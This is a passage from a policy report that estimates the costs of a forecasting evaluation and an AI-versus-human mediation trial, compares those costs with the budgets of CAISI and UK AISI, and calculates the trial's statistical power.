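| Participants' time | None | 1,000 people × 2 hours × $20 = $40,000 |
| Prizes, or money to bargain over | $175,000 | 1,000 people × $20 = $20,000 |
| Experts who review the agreements | None | 500 agreements × 2 reviewers × 30 minutes × $100 = $50,000 |
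| Models, searches and software | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $1,275,000 | $960,000 |

The staff cost comes from IFP, and the prizes and the numbers of questions and forecasters come from Metaculus. The hourly rates, hours and computing costs are assumptions, and anyone planning a real test should replace them with actual quotes.

The forecasting total looks high next to the $532,400 that Metaculus received for its series of tournaments, partly because the example assumes government-level staff costs and no donated credits. A non-profit that already had a platform and experienced question writers could probably do the same work for less.

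Together the two tests would cost about $2.2 million a year, which is about 15% of CAISI's budget and about 2.5% of UK AISI's. UK AISI could afford both without giving up much. At CAISI they would displace other work, so it would probably need a new appropriation or an outside partner.

The mediation trial would detect only fairly large differences. If about half of all disputes settle, 167 disputes per group give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 15 percentage points between the settlement rates of AI and human mediators (2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ 167) = 0.15). Detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,570 disputes per group, or more than 9,000 people. A first trial with 1,000 participants could show that an AI mediator is much better or much worse than a professional, but not that the two are equally good.

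The largest uncertainty in the budget is how long each dispute lasts. A quarrel over a refund might take three hours of a mediator's time, but a dispute about a shared water supply could easily take 30, plus 15 hours from each participant. The cost of mediators and participants would then rise from $140,000 to $1.3 million, and the whole trial would cost about $2.1 million, close to the $1.9 million price of the laboratory trial of AI help in biology. Before paying for a full trial, a funder could begin with short disputes and add a few dozen long ones to learn whether success in short disputes predicts success in long ones.
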